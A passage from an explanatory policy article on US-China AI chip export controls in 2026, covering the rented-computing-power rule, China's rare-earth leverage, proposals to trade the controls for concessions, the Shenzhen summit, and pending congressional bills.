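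China's actions since the November 2026 rule on rented computing power have been milder than its statements. On 17 November the commerce ministry said the rule broke understandings between the two leaders and promised countermeasures "if the US persists", according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. A week later it extended the suspension of the minerals ban to 27 January 2027. China may be waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule, because existing data centres have until February to get licences. It may also want to save the threat for the talks on extending the truce, which expires on 10 January.

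The United States would need other sources of gallium and rare earths even if it gave up the chip controls. China also used its minerals as leverage in the 2025 tariff dispute, which helped force Washington to back down.

### Trading the controls away

Beijing dislikes the controls, so the United States could offer to relax them in exchange for something else. Trump has moved in this direction. He allowed H200 sales weeks after meeting Xi in South Korea. In November 2026 he told Fox News that China might be able to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The 16-bit speed of Nvidia's chips has doubled about every 1.43 years. At that rate, the newest chips would be 2.6 to 4.3 times as fast as the ones China could buy.

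Trump also acknowledged that diplomacy affects the timing of controls. Asked about his administration's disagreements over how hard to press Beijing, he said, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there". The rule on rented computing power came out the same day, two days before he landed in Shenzhen.

Opponents of such deals argue that China's gains would last longer than those of the United States. A Chinese company can use an H200 for years after it arrives, even if relations between the two governments worsen. China first suspended the minerals ban for a year, then extended the suspension by only two months, and it can cancel an order for soybeans in a day. If Washington gave up chips for promises like these, it might have to make further concessions at the next summit. The objection is weaker when Washington could also reverse what it gave, such as licences for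 rented computing power abroad.

The H200 was also a poor concession because Beijing did not want it. According to Brookings, US trade representative Jamieson Greer said chip controls were not a major topic when Trump and Xi met in May 2026. China had not bought any H200s by then. Feith suggests that some Chinese officials may be holding out for Blackwell. Beijing protested far more strongly when Washington moved against rented chips, which Chinese laboratories were already using, so access to them is probably worth more to Beijing in a negotiation.

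The Shenzhen summit of 19 November did not settle the matter. Neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's account of the meeting mentioned chips, HeadTopics reports. The leaders' earlier meetings in 2026 had produced a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of trade and an agreement to communicate better about AI risks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

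Congress may limit what Trump can offer there. The MATCH Act would fix the equipment controls for five years. The AI Overwatch Act, which Feith also supports, would write limits on the most capable AI chips into law and require the Commerce Department to notify Congress before approving sensitive licences. The bills would leave a president with less to trade with Beijing, but would give Chinese companies and American allies a better idea of which rules will still apply in two years.
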